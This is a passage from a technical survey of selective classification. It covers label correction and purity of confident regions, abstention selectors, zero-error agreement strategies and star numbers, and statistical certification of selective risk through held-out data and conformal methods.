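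Relabelling also conflicts with this assumption. After correction, inputs with a posterior of 0.8 all carry the same label, so a flexible network scores them near 1. The error of about 0.2 is far above an ε₀ of 0.02, although no recorded label in the region is wrong. The predicted label is unaffected, but the scores no longer estimate the posterior. An operator who applies Chow's rule to them at c = 0.25 would accept corrected inputs with a posterior of 0.6, which the rule is meant to reject.

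### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with other methods for noisy labels in 2021. The table shows test accuracy, where "35% noise" means that they changed 35% of the training labels:

| Data | Ordinary training | Best other method | Progressive correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% noise | 78.1% | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% noise | 42.0% | 41.5% | 42.7% |
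| CIFAR-100, 35% noise | 57.7% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Clothing1M | 68.9% | 73.5% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best competing method was Zheng and colleagues' earlier correction rule. Clothing1M contains a million product photos from shopping websites, and the photos' labels are wrong in unknown ways. At 70% noise, the gain over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs.

These figures do not measure purity, since an increase from 78.1% to 82.8% could come entirely from inputs near the boundary while the confident region stays as impure as before. The CIFAR experiments could have tested purity directly, because Zhang and colleagues knew the Bayes label of every training image. They used the scores of a network trained on the original labels as the true posteriors and drew the clean labels from them. But their tables report only test accuracy. Accuracy changed by less than one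 percentage point when they varied the starting threshold and the step size, although the proof limits both.

The algorithm can also reinforce its own mistakes. A network that confidently swaps 1 and 7 on a small group of clear scans would relabel the whole group, including the scans the clerk had recorded correctly, and the next network would train on these wrong labels. The theory rules this out by assuming that confident scores are accurate, but Zheng and colleagues warn that methods that select data too aggressively can accumulate irreversible errors.

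### Removing wrong labels from candidate sets

Wrong labels can also enter the data as extra candidates, for example when two annotators disagree on a scan and it gets the label set {1, 7}. *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* adapts the growing region to such data. After a warm-up, the algorithm removes a candidate if its score is far enough below the top score. It then retrains, and reduces the required gap once it finds no more candidates to remove.

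The paper's assumptions resemble those of Zhang and colleagues, with the runner-up margin in place of |η(x) − 1/2|. The paper also assumes that a wrong label enters the candidate set with probability at most a constant times its posterior, so wrong candidates must be plausible. Here ε₀ is again the score error that remains when confident inputs have no wrong candidates. The proof bounds the error of each score by 3ε₀ and the error of a difference between two scores by 6ε₀. The algorithm may therefore remove a candidate that trails by e + 6ε₀.

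The theorem measures the region by the posterior of the correct label minus e, which varies between inputs. The same argument works if we replace that posterior with 1, the largest possible runner-up margin. Then 1 − e grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε₀/(αℓ) per round, as with two classes, and growth stops at a runner-up margin of 6ε₀. With two classes, the runner-up margin is 2|η(x) − 1/2|, so this is the same limit as |η(x) − 1/2| = 3ε₀.

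As in the two-class case, the proof treats every input in L(e) as corrected. But the algorithm uses estimated scores, so it is guaranteed to remove the wrong candidates only for inputs with a true margin of at least e + 12ε₀.

The experiments again mostly measure accuracy. Adding the purification step to PRODEN, an existing training loss, raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.1% to 57.7% on CIFAR-100. The paper also plots an estimate of the purified region during training on *Lost*, a small set of faces with candidate names. The estimate grows steadily, but it treats a network's scores as the true posteriors, and the paper says it may be inaccurate.

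### Replacing the pure set with a coverage guarantee

In 2025, Fuchs and Kalinke replaced the hand-tuned threshold of progressive purification with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Their algorithm sets aside a fifth of the training examples. In each round, it finds the network's highest score among the candidate labels of each held-out example, and picks a cut-off that all but a small share of these scores exceed. In the other examples, it then removes every candidate that scores below the cut-off, unless this would leave an example with no candidates. If the cut-off is 0.30, a scan with scores of 0.62 for 1 and 0.25 for 7 keeps only the 1.

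Because the network labels the held-out examples, the proof has to allow for the network's mistakes. The retained set contains the Bayes label whenever the network's top label is the Bayes label and its score exceeds the cut-off. The set therefore misses the Bayes label on at most the share of inputs where the top label is not the Bayes label, plus the share where the top score does not exceed the cut-off. The proof shows that the first share shrinks as the training set grows, under assumptions about the loss and the posteriors. The second share is close to the one chosen when setting the cut-off.

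This average guarantee is weaker than purity, even where a set has shrunk to a single label. Suppose the sets miss the Bayes label on 5% of all inputs, and 20% of inputs have a single-label set. If all the misses fall among these inputs, a quarter of the single labels are wrong, even though they look the safest.

The guarantee also assumes label noise in which every candidate set containing the correct label is equally likely, whatever the input. With ten classes, each possible set has probability 1/511. But progressive purification was designed for candidate sets that depend on the input, and Fuchs and Kalinke generate such sets in four of their six tests with artificial candidates, so the theorem doesn't cover those four tests.

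Fuchs and Kalinke's conformal cleaning method still often improves accuracy. They compared each classifier with six others on twelve datasets, for 72 comparisons each. Cleaning raised the number of significant wins from 26 to 44 for PRODEN and from 27 to 44 for progressive purification. Two other methods hardly changed, which Fuchs and Kalinke attribute to the fact that those methods already use predicted labels in training. But on CIFAR-10, cleaning lowered PRODEN's accuracy from 86.4% to 85.3%.

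### Inputs that no correction can help

Label correction does not reach the decision boundary, and more data would not help much there. Estimating a posterior of 0.52 to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 independent labels of the same input. At a posterior of exactly 0.5, both labels are equally likely, so neither would be a correction.

One can leave such examples out of training. *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* links each example to its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and keeps the largest connected group of each class. It then drops an example if too few of its neighbours have the same label. In the proof, the required share of agreeing neighbours must exceed (1 + |a − b|)/2, which is 0.6 for the clerk's error rates. But users will submit ambiguous scans after training, so the classifier needs a way to reject them.

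In *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a separate selector for this purpose. They assume that each input belongs to either an informative or an uninformative region, but that nobody knows which. Labels agree with a fixed target rule with probability at least 3/4 + λ/2 in the informative region and at most 3/4 − λ/2 in the uninformative region. With λ = 1/2, labels are always right in the informative region and no better than coin flips in the uninformative one. With λ = 0.1, the bounds are 0.80 and 0.70.

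The selector cannot learn from the regions directly, so it learns from the classifier's mistakes. Its loss is β if it accepts an input that the classifier gets wrong, 1 if it rejects an input that the classifier gets right, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier is right with probability p at x, the expected loss is β(1 − p) for accepting and p for rejecting, so accepting has the lower expected loss when p exceeds β/(1 + β). With β = 3, this threshold is 0.75, which is halfway between the values of p in the two regions for every λ.

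For a fixed classifier, this loss leads to the same selector as the usual abstention loss, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as quite different. Multiplying the abstention loss, with rejection penalty c = 1/(1 + β), by 1 + β and subtracting 1 whenever the classifier is wrong gives the selector loss in all four cases (correct or wrong, accepted or rejected). The subtracted term doesn't depend on the selector, so choosing β = 3 is the same as choosing a rejection penalty of 0.25. The new element is that β follows from the assumed gap between the regions, so the operator doesn't have to choose the penalty.

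They prove that, with enough data and a classifier that is accurate in the informative region, the learned selector agrees with the ideal one on most inputs. With a million possible selectors, λ = 1/2 and a failure probability of 10%, their bound requires about 1.5 million labelled examples to keep disagreement below 10% of inputs. This is another average guarantee, so the accepted region may still contain some inputs with random labels.

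The proof assumes a gap, meaning that no input has a probability of agreement between 3/4 − λ/2 and 3/4 + λ/2. Progressive correction instead requires inputs at every distance from the boundary, since its region cannot grow without them. A dataset is therefore unlikely to meet both conditions.

Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the classifier and the selector. When training the classifier, they give more weight to the examples the selector accepts. If the classifier memorises its training labels, including the random ones, it is right on every training example, so the selector learns to accept everything. To make training more stable, they average the classifier's correctness on each example over the last ten passes through the data.

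Their main experiments test whether the selector finds the right region. In one, images of clothes have informative labels and images of digits have random ones. In the other, both regions contain photographs of house numbers, with 0 to 4 informative and 5 to 9 not. The score is average precision, which is 1 if every informative input ranks above every uninformative one:

| Data | Labels | Threshold on ordinary confidence | Learned selector |
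|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and digits, all data | λ = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clothes and digits, a quarter of the data | λ = 0.1 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| House numbers, all data | λ = 0.5 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| House numbers, a quarter of the data | λ = 0.1 | 0.883 | 0.848 |

The selector has a clear advantage only when the gap is small and the two regions look very different. On house numbers, a simple confidence threshold does about as well, although a selector variant that shares its network with the classifier reaches 0.892 in the last row.

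Candidate sets allow a similar approach. In *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option*, Fuchs, Kalinke and Böhm (2024) collect evidence from the nearest training examples. A neighbour with the candidates {1, 7} gives half its weight to that set and half to the set of all labels, which represents ignorance. A second neighbour, whose only candidate is 1, splits its weight equally between {1} and all labels. Combining the two gives a weight of 1/2 to {1}, 1/4 to {1, 7} and 1/4 to all labels. The evidence is then between 1/2 and 1 for label 1, and between 0 and 1/2 for label 7. The algorithm requires more confidence to answer when the neighbours have more wrong candidates. In Fuchs and colleagues' tests, it gave a better trade-off between the number and accuracy of accepted predictions than existing methods with a confidence threshold.

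## Zero error by agreement among all consistent classifiers

Margin methods need accurate scores at every input, which neither training nor relabelling guarantees. El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy uses no scores. It keeps every classifier that fits the training sample and answers only where all of them agree. However, it assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true labelling rule belongs to a family of classifiers chosen in advance, such as all linear classifiers. As Jiang notes, Rivest and Sloan studied the same goal in 1988 under the name "reliable and probably useful learning".

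### Why agreement rules out errors

Let F be the family of classifiers and f* the target, the rule in F that determines every label. A classifier in F is consistent if it labels all m training examples correctly, and the version space is the set of all consistent classifiers. The strategy picks any consistent classifier f and accepts x only if all classifiers in the version space give x the same label.

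The target f* labels the training sample correctly, so it belongs to the version space. All classifiers in the version space agree on every accepted input, so f(x) = f*(x) there and the selective risk is zero. Because the labels contain no noise, the accepted region is pure in all three senses of "correct".

The zero-error guarantee holds for every sample, not just with high probability. A small or unlucky sample lowers coverage but cannot cause an error. The proof does not use the distribution of the inputs, so test inputs from another distribution cannot cause errors either.

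No other strategy with the same guarantee can accept more inputs. Suppose another strategy accepts an input on which two consistent classifiers disagree, and gives the first classifier's label. The same training sample can also occur when the second classifier is the target, and the strategy would then give the same label and be wrong. A strategy guaranteed never to err must therefore reject this input.

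### The gap around an unknown threshold

Let inputs be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 at or above an unknown threshold θ and label 0 below it. The family contains every threshold rule of this form. Suppose θ = 0.55 and the sample has label 0 at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.48, and label 1 at 0.61 and 0.90. Every threshold above 0.48 and up to 0.61 fits the sample. These rules all give 0 up to 0.48 and 1 from 0.61 onwards, so the strategy predicts a label in those two regions and rejects inputs between them.

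The gap runs from θ to the nearest example on each side. The left part is longer than u only if no example lies within u below θ, which has probability (1 − u)^m. Integrating this from 0 to θ gives the average length of the left part. Doing the same on the right and adding the two gives

expected length of the gap = (2 − θ^(m+1) − (1 − θ)^(m+1)) / (m + 1).

Unless θ is very close to 0 or 1, this is about 2/(m + 1), or 2% of all inputs for 99 examples. The m examples cut the interval into m + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(m + 1). The piece around θ is about twice as long as average, because a longer piece is more likely to contain a given point.

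One wrong label can break the guarantee. If a clerk records the example at 0.61 as 0, thresholds between 0.61 and 0.90 still fit the sample, and the strategy wrongly labels every input between 0.55 and 0.61 as 0. If the clerk instead records the example at 0.10 as 1, no threshold fits and the version space is empty, so the problem is at least visible. The digit machine would soon have an empty version space too, because identical type C scans can have different labels.

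### How much the strategy rejects

For a finite family, counting gives a coverage guarantee. Take any group of classifiers that disagree on more than a share r of inputs. The version space can contain this group only if no training example falls where its members disagree, which has probability at most (1 − r)^m ≤ e^(−rm). There are at most 2^|F| groups, where |F| is the number of classifiers in the family. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

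rejected share ≤ (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the rejection rate is 0.72%. With the same numbers, a consistent classifier that answers everywhere has an error rate of at most (ln |F| + ln(1/δ))/m, or 0.076%. Guaranteeing zero error can thus require far more data, because the rejection limit grows with |F| rather than ln |F|.

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this dependence on |F| is unavoidable. In their example, each classifier gives label 1 to exactly one of n inputs. An example with label 0 eliminates only one classifier, so the strategy rejects all unseen inputs until it sees the one labeled 1, even though answering 0 everywhere would be wrong at only one input.

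For an infinite family, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets ")(", and label them by a straight line between the arcs. Because of the bulge, for any unseen point on either arc, some line separates it from the training points on that arc and leaves it on the same side as the other arc. This line fits every training example but gives the point the other label, so the strategy rejects the point. Coverage is therefore zero for any finite sample, however large.

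Ordinary learning works on the arcs because the number of samples it needs depends on the VC dimension, V. This is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Hanneke (2015) recounts in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that the error rate of any consistent classifier is at most of order (V log(m/V) + log(1/δ))/m.

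Agreement depends on the star number instead. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced it for algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled. The star number s is the largest number of points for which the family contains a base classifier and, for each point, another classifier that differs from the base at that point and at none of the others. On the right arc, a line can change the label of any one point alone, so s is infinite. With thresholds, only the point nearest the threshold on each side can change alone, so s = 2.

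| Family | VC dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 |
| Intervals at least 0.1 wide, inputs from 0 to 1 | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| All intervals on a line | 2 | infinite |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | 3 | infinite |

The star number is at least the VC dimension, because a family of classifiers that can give a set of points every combination of labels can label them all 0 and can also change the label of any one point alone.

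Hanneke proved that, for any distribution of inputs, the rejected share is at most (21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. Jiang improves this bound to 6.33(s + ln(2/δ))/m. For intervals at least 0.1 wide, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two bounds are 5.3% and 1.6%. Jiang also proves that the average rejected share can always be kept to at most s/(m + 1), which gives 2/(m + 1) for thresholds, as in the example. For some distributions, no error-free strategy can improve on s/(m + 1) by more than a factor of about 5.4.

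An infinite star number describes the worst arrangement of inputs, and others can be much easier. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse linear classifiers on a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves in several dimensions. The examples that determine the version space are all corners of the smallest convex shape around the examples of their label. On the arcs every example is a corner, but among m Gaussian examples in D dimensions the average number of corners grows only like (log m)^(D − 1). El-Yaniv and Wiener deduce that the rejected share is at most of order

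(log m)^(D²) / (m δ^((D + 3)/2)),

which shrinks almost as fast as 1/m.

This result describes growth rates but gives no useful figure for realistic sample sizes. With two dimensions, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the expression equals 65 even without its unknown constant, although a share cannot exceed 1. An operator can estimate the actual coverage by running the strategy on unlabelled inputs and measuring the fraction it accepts.

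### Two checks for each input

The version space is usually infinite, but the strategy does not have to list its classifiers. It adds x to the training set with label 1 and checks whether some classifier in the family fits all m + 1 examples, then repeats the check with label 0. If both checks succeed, two consistent classifiers disagree at x, so the strategy rejects it. If only one succeeds, every consistent classifier gives x that label. In the threshold example, 0.55 fits with either label, but 0.40 cannot have label 1 because the example at 0.48 has label 0.

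For linear classifiers, each check tests whether a flat boundary can separate two sets of points. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a method whose worst-case time is of order mr³, where r is at most the number of dimensions plus 1. Training needs no extra work, but the operator has to keep the training data and run both checks on every new input.

A neural network that can memorise arbitrary labels can fit the training set while assigning either label to a new input. Both checks then succeed, so the strategy rejects every input outside the training set.

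### Agreement and confidence scores

El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that thresholding soft scores does not give the optimal selection function for zero error. Thresholding is still the usual approach when the predictor is already fixed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* calls it post-hoc selection and applies it to language models.

For example, take all linear classifiers in the plane and two training examples, (−1, 0) with label 0 and (1, 0) with label 1. Suppose the trained classifier separates them with the vertical line through the origin, and an input's score is its distance from that line. The input (1.1, 0) has a score of 1.1 and (3, 100) has a score of 3, so any threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second.

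The agreement strategy does the opposite, accepting (1.1, 0) and rejecting (3, 100). Along the horizontal axis, a linear classifier's label can change only once, and the two examples force that change to happen between −1 and 1, so every consistent classifier gives (1.1, 0) the label 1. A slightly tilted line through the origin also fits both examples but gives (3, 100) the label 0. The point (3, 100) is far from the boundary but also far from the data.

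A margin level set that contains (3, 100) is pure only if the label there is correct. The purity theorem guarantees a correct label by assuming that the uniform error is small, which two examples cannot establish. Requiring all consistent classifiers to agree avoids this assumption. However, this approach cannot handle type B scans, whose labels are partly random, while a margin method can accept them.

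In the noise-free case, a system can combine the two methods by accepting every input on which all consistent classifiers agree and using a margin to choose among the rest. The first group adds no errors, so the combination is at least as good as the margin alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that combining them improved the risk-coverage curve of linear classifiers that reject by distance from the boundary.

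A simpler combination accepts some of the remaining inputs at random. If a consistent classifier errs on 0.5% of all inputs and the agreement region covers 90%, accepting half of the rest raises coverage to 95%, with a selective risk of 0.25/95, or 0.26%.

### Matching the best classifier when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, often no classifier fits the whole sample. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, which El-Yaniv and Wiener published in 2011, therefore replaces the true rule with h*, the classifier in the family with the lowest true error rate. The strategy has three steps:

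1. Find ĥ, the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training sample.
2. Keep every classifier whose training error rate is at most T above that of ĥ, where T = 4√(2(V ln(2em/V) + ln(8/δ))/m) and e ≈ 2.718.
3. Give the label of ĥ where all the kept classifiers agree, and reject everything else.

The tolerance T is large enough that, with high probability, the kept set contains h*. In that case ĥ and h* give the same label at every accepted input, so they have the same selective risk.

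This guarantee is that accepted predictions agree with h*, which may differ from the Bayes label. If the family contains the Bayes classifier, the accepted region is pure, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Otherwise, the kept classifiers can all be wrong on the same inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the label is 1 between 5 and 9.5 and 0 elsewhere, while the family contains only thresholds. The best threshold is 5, which is wrong on 5% of inputs. With enough data, all the kept thresholds are close to 5, so the strategy accepts every input above 9.5 and wrongly labels it 1.

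The tolerance T also shrinks slowly. For lines in the plane and δ = 0.05, it is 0.33 with 10,000 examples and 0.039 with a million. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the rejected share goes to zero if classifiers with nearly the lowest error rate also give nearly the same labels as h*, and the region where such classifiers disagree shrinks in proportion. Even in the best case covered by their bound, the rejected share is of order 1/√m, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/m for thresholds without noise.

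The counterpart of the two checks here is to retrain the classifier while forcing it to give x the opposite label, and to measure how much its training error rate rises. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this rise the disbelief index, and the strategy rejects x exactly when the index is at most T. Testing for agreement therefore means comparing a score with a threshold, but computing this score requires retraining for every input.

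Finding the classifier with the lowest training error is computationally hard, so the experiments approximate it with linear support vector machines. To force a label on x, El-Yaniv and Wiener add x to the training data with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. They take the median index over 11 resampled training sets and compare it with distance from the boundary on six medical datasets, using 100 training examples and 500 repetitions.

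Rejection by the disbelief index gave lower error rates than rejection by distance on five datasets and tied with it on the sixth. On the Pima dataset, rejection by distance never brought the error rate below 8%, while rejection by disbelief brought it to zero as the rejection rate rose. The theory does not explain this success. With 100 examples, T is above 1 even for lines in the plane, so the theoretical strategy would keep every classifier and reject nearly everything.

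Rejection can also speed up learning from noisy labels. Without it, the best general guarantee is an error rate within order √(V/m) of the best classifier's. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) proves that when the rejection cost is slightly below 1/2, the total cost exceeds the best classifier's error rate by at most order (V/m) log(m/V). For V = 3 and 10,000 examples, the two rates are 1.7% and 0.24%, ignoring constants. The method builds on averages of two classifiers with outputs 0 and 1, and it rejects where they disagree and the average is 1/2. The guarantee covers the average cost, not individual accepted inputs.

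### The sample cost of a confidence threshold

Jiang's *Answer or Abstain* (November 2026) connects ordinary learning with learning without errors. For a confidence threshold t, abstaining loses 1 point compared with a correct answer, and a wrong answer loses w = 1/(1 − t) points. The paper studies how fast the expected loss falls with the number of examples m when labels have no noise, for the hardest target and distribution of inputs.

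When t ≤ 1/2, abstaining does not help, because a coin flip between two labels loses at most w/2 ≤ 1 points on average. The loss is then of order wV/m for large samples. At t = 1, where the learner must never err, the loss is of order s/m. For t between 1/2 and 1, abstaining can lower the loss by at most a factor of w/2 = 1/(2(1 − t)).

The threshold example shows the change. For large m, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap, whose average length is about 2/m. One rule never abstains and switches labels at the middle of the gap. A second rule abstains only where its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 − t, and the zero-error strategy abstains on the whole gap. Their expected losses, in units of 1/m, are:

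| t | Loss for a wrong answer | Never abstain | Abstain in the middle of the gap | Abstain on the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.0 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

For a general family, Jiang replaces V and s with the value of a panel system, which consists of two layers of labellings that the family can produce on some set of points. Each labelling in the lower layer differs in exactly one label from at least a labellings in the upper layer, and each upper labelling from at least b lower ones. The value is the smaller of a and (w − 1)b. The largest value of any panel system on m + 1 points, divided by m, gives the worst-case loss up to constant factors.

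A base classifier and its s variants form a panel system with a = s and b = 1, whose value is the smaller of w − 1 and s. In general, for large samples, the largest value lies between V/2 and s. V and s do not determine this value, because families with the same V and s can have losses that differ by a factor of up to about the smaller of w and V.

Some families reach the full factor of w/2. If every assignment of two labels to a list of questions is possible, the two answers to an unseen question are equally likely. Guessing then loses w/2 points on average, while abstaining loses 1. Jiang relates this case to language models that must answer questions about arbitrary facts.

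For intervals, and for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, abstaining lowers the loss by only a constant factor once the sample is large compared with w. Suppose the family contains all intervals, which label inputs 1 inside and 0 outside, and all 10,000 training labels are 0. A tiny interval could lie between any two neighbouring examples, so the zero-error strategy rejects every unseen input. But if the true interval covered more than 0.03% of inputs, it would have contained at least one training example with probability above 95%. A classifier that always answers 0 is therefore very likely to have an error rate of at most 0.03%.

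## Certifying an error rate from held-out labels

Margin methods need accurate scores at every input, and the agreement strategy needs noise-free labels, but a third approach needs neither. The operator runs a trained classifier on labelled examples held out from training and counts its errors on the ones it accepts. If new inputs come from the same distribution, the count gives a certificate, a bound on selective risk that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the labelled sample. The bound applies to the accepted inputs as a group, so it cannot show that a region is pure.

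### Why a finite sample cannot certify purity

Suppose the classifier accepts n held-out examples and gets all of them right. If its true selective risk is b, this happens with probability (1 − b)^n. Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for b gives the upper bound

selective risk ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n),

which fails for at most a share δ of samples. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3/n. Ten times as many examples lower it to 0.03%, but no finite n brings it to zero. Among a million accepted inputs, a bound of 0.3% still leaves room for 3,000 errors.

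With noisy labels, even an unlimited held-out sample would not show whether the accepted region is pure. Suppose a classifier disagrees with 4% of the observed labels there. The region is pure if every accepted input resembles a type A scan, whose Bayes label is wrong 4% of the time. But the labels may instead be certain, with the classifier always right on 96% of accepted inputs and always wrong on the rest. The number of errors in a held-out sample has the same distribution in both cases, so a certificate can only limit the impure share of the region to twice the certified risk.

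### Selection with guaranteed risk

The zero-errors bound assumes that the operator fixed the acceptance threshold before seeing the held-out labels. In practice, operators want to use those labels to find the threshold with the most coverage that still meets a risk target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure for this that works with any confidence score, such as the largest softmax score or the margin over rejection. It takes m labelled examples, a target risk r* and a failure probability δ:

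1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle example as the threshold. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which n independent answers would contain that few errors with probability only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This b is the risk bound for the threshold.
4. If b is below r*, move to a lower threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise move to a higher one. Each move halves the range that remains.
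5. After k rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With zero errors, step 3 gives the bound 1 − (δ/k)^(1/n). Dividing δ by k corrects for trying several thresholds. If each of the k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. For 5,000 examples, k is 13. The last bound can exceed r* if the confidence score ranks inputs badly, so the operator has to check it.

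Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate without rejection. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ = 0.001. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 2%, it accepted 84.7%.

However, the paper's certificate for the 1% target is tighter than its own formula allows. The reported figures imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images in the half used to choose the threshold. If the true risk were 1%, a sample of this size would contain 31 or fewer errors about 11% of the time, so these counts cannot rule out a risk of 1% with 99.9% confidence. Solving step 3 with these counts gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%.

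The proof also has a gap, because it treats the k thresholds as fixed, but the search chooses each one after seeing the errors at the previous one. Depending on the labels, the search could stop at almost any of the m examples, and dividing δ by 13 does not correct for thousands of possible thresholds. The procedure is still used. For example, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it to decide which matches between mass spectra and molecular structures to accept.

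### Testing a fixed list of thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, avoid this gap by fixing the list of thresholds in advance. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that its selective risk exceeds the target α. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer among the accepted examples if the risk were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the risk is at most α, so they certify the threshold.

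Suppose an operator has 1,000 held-out examples, a target of 2% and δ = 0.05:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Error rate in the sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.018 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 0.019 |
| 0.70 | 800 | 14 | 1.75% | 0.37 |

The Bonferroni correction divides δ = 0.05 by the number of thresholds, so each p-value must be at most 0.0125, and none of the four thresholds passes. Fixed sequence testing instead tests the thresholds in a set order, here from the strictest down, compares each p-value with the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. It certifies 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, so the operator can accept 60% of inputs. The 0.70 threshold fails even though its error rate in the sample is below 2%, because a true risk of 2% would often produce such a sample.

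Fixed sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first threshold that fails. It can certify a threshold whose true risk exceeds α only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however the risk changes along the list, but the operator must choose the order without looking at the held-out labels. A poor order can waste the data. If the list had started with a threshold that accepts only 100 examples, even zero errors would give a p-value of 0.13, and the procedure would have stopped without certifying anything.

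The operator may use any certified threshold, even one chosen after looking at the same data, because with probability at least 1 − δ all of them meet the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 5,000 held-out images, 1,001 thresholds, a target risk of 15% and δ = 0.1. They left out thresholds that accept fewer than 25 images. Across their experiments, fixed sequence testing did much better than Bonferroni.

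### Bounds on the expected error

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. It applies to a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises, such as a loss of 1 if the classifier accepts an input and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. It picks the lowest threshold at which

(sum of the n held-out losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 amounts to assuming the new input has the worst possible loss, so the expected loss on that input is at most α. This expectation is an average over both the held-out sample and the new input, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

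With 999 held-out examples and α = 1%, the expected-error rule allows nine errors, while a certificate with δ = 0.05 for one fixed threshold allows only four. The certificate is stricter because it must hold for at least 95% of samples. Suppose half of all possible samples lead to a threshold with an error rate of 0.5% and the other half to one with 1.5%. The average is 1%, so the expected-error guarantee holds, but half of all operators exceed the target. A certificate would limit that share to 5%, though it would not limit the error rate within that 5%.

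In this example, α limits errors as a share of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) treats the two quantities as separate targets. A limit on total risk suits a fixed budget, such as the money a drug company can afford to lose on false leads, while a limit on risk per accepted case suits a hospital that wants to use only reliable predictions.

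Bai and Jin's method uses the held-out data to calculate a number E ≥ 0 for each new input, such that the average of the loss times E is at most 1. To control total risk, the system accepts an input only if E is at least 1/α. The loss on an accepted input is then at most α times the loss times E, so the average loss over all inputs, counting rejected inputs as zero, is at most α. The method doesn't need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once.

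One method for controlling risk per accepted case averages the error rate among accepted inputs over batches of new inputs, counting a batch with no accepted inputs as zero. A system that accepts inputs in only one batch out of ten, and gets half of those inputs wrong, has a measured risk of 5%. For large batches, this measure is close to ordinary selective risk.

A similar confusion arises with conformal prediction, which an operator can turn into a selective classifier by accepting only inputs whose label set contains a single label. As in the example of the cleaned candidate sets, these single-label answers can be wrong far more often than the sets as a whole, and Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, give the same warning. With two classes, a set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is. If the sets miss the true label with probability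 exactly ε, then

error rate among single-label answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

If ε = 5%, no sets are empty and 40% of inputs get single-label sets, the error rate on those inputs is 12.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that several earlier papers used wrong formulas for this rate. Their corrected bound has a second parameter for the chance of an unlucky held-out sample, because the actual miss rate depends on that sample when the operator reuses it for all predictions.

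### Why selective risk needs special care

Selective risk is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change with the threshold. Ndaoud and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable selective risk never rises as a classifier rejects more inputs. With estimated scores, however, raising the threshold can increase the error rate, as it did for the payment records.

To apply conformal risk control, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* uses the abstention loss with a rejection cost of α, which is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, 0 for an accepted right answer and α for a rejection. If the classifier accepts anything, its average loss is at most α exactly when its selective risk is at most α. But raising the threshold can increase the loss, because the loss on an input that the classifier labels correctly goes from 0 to α when the input is rejected.

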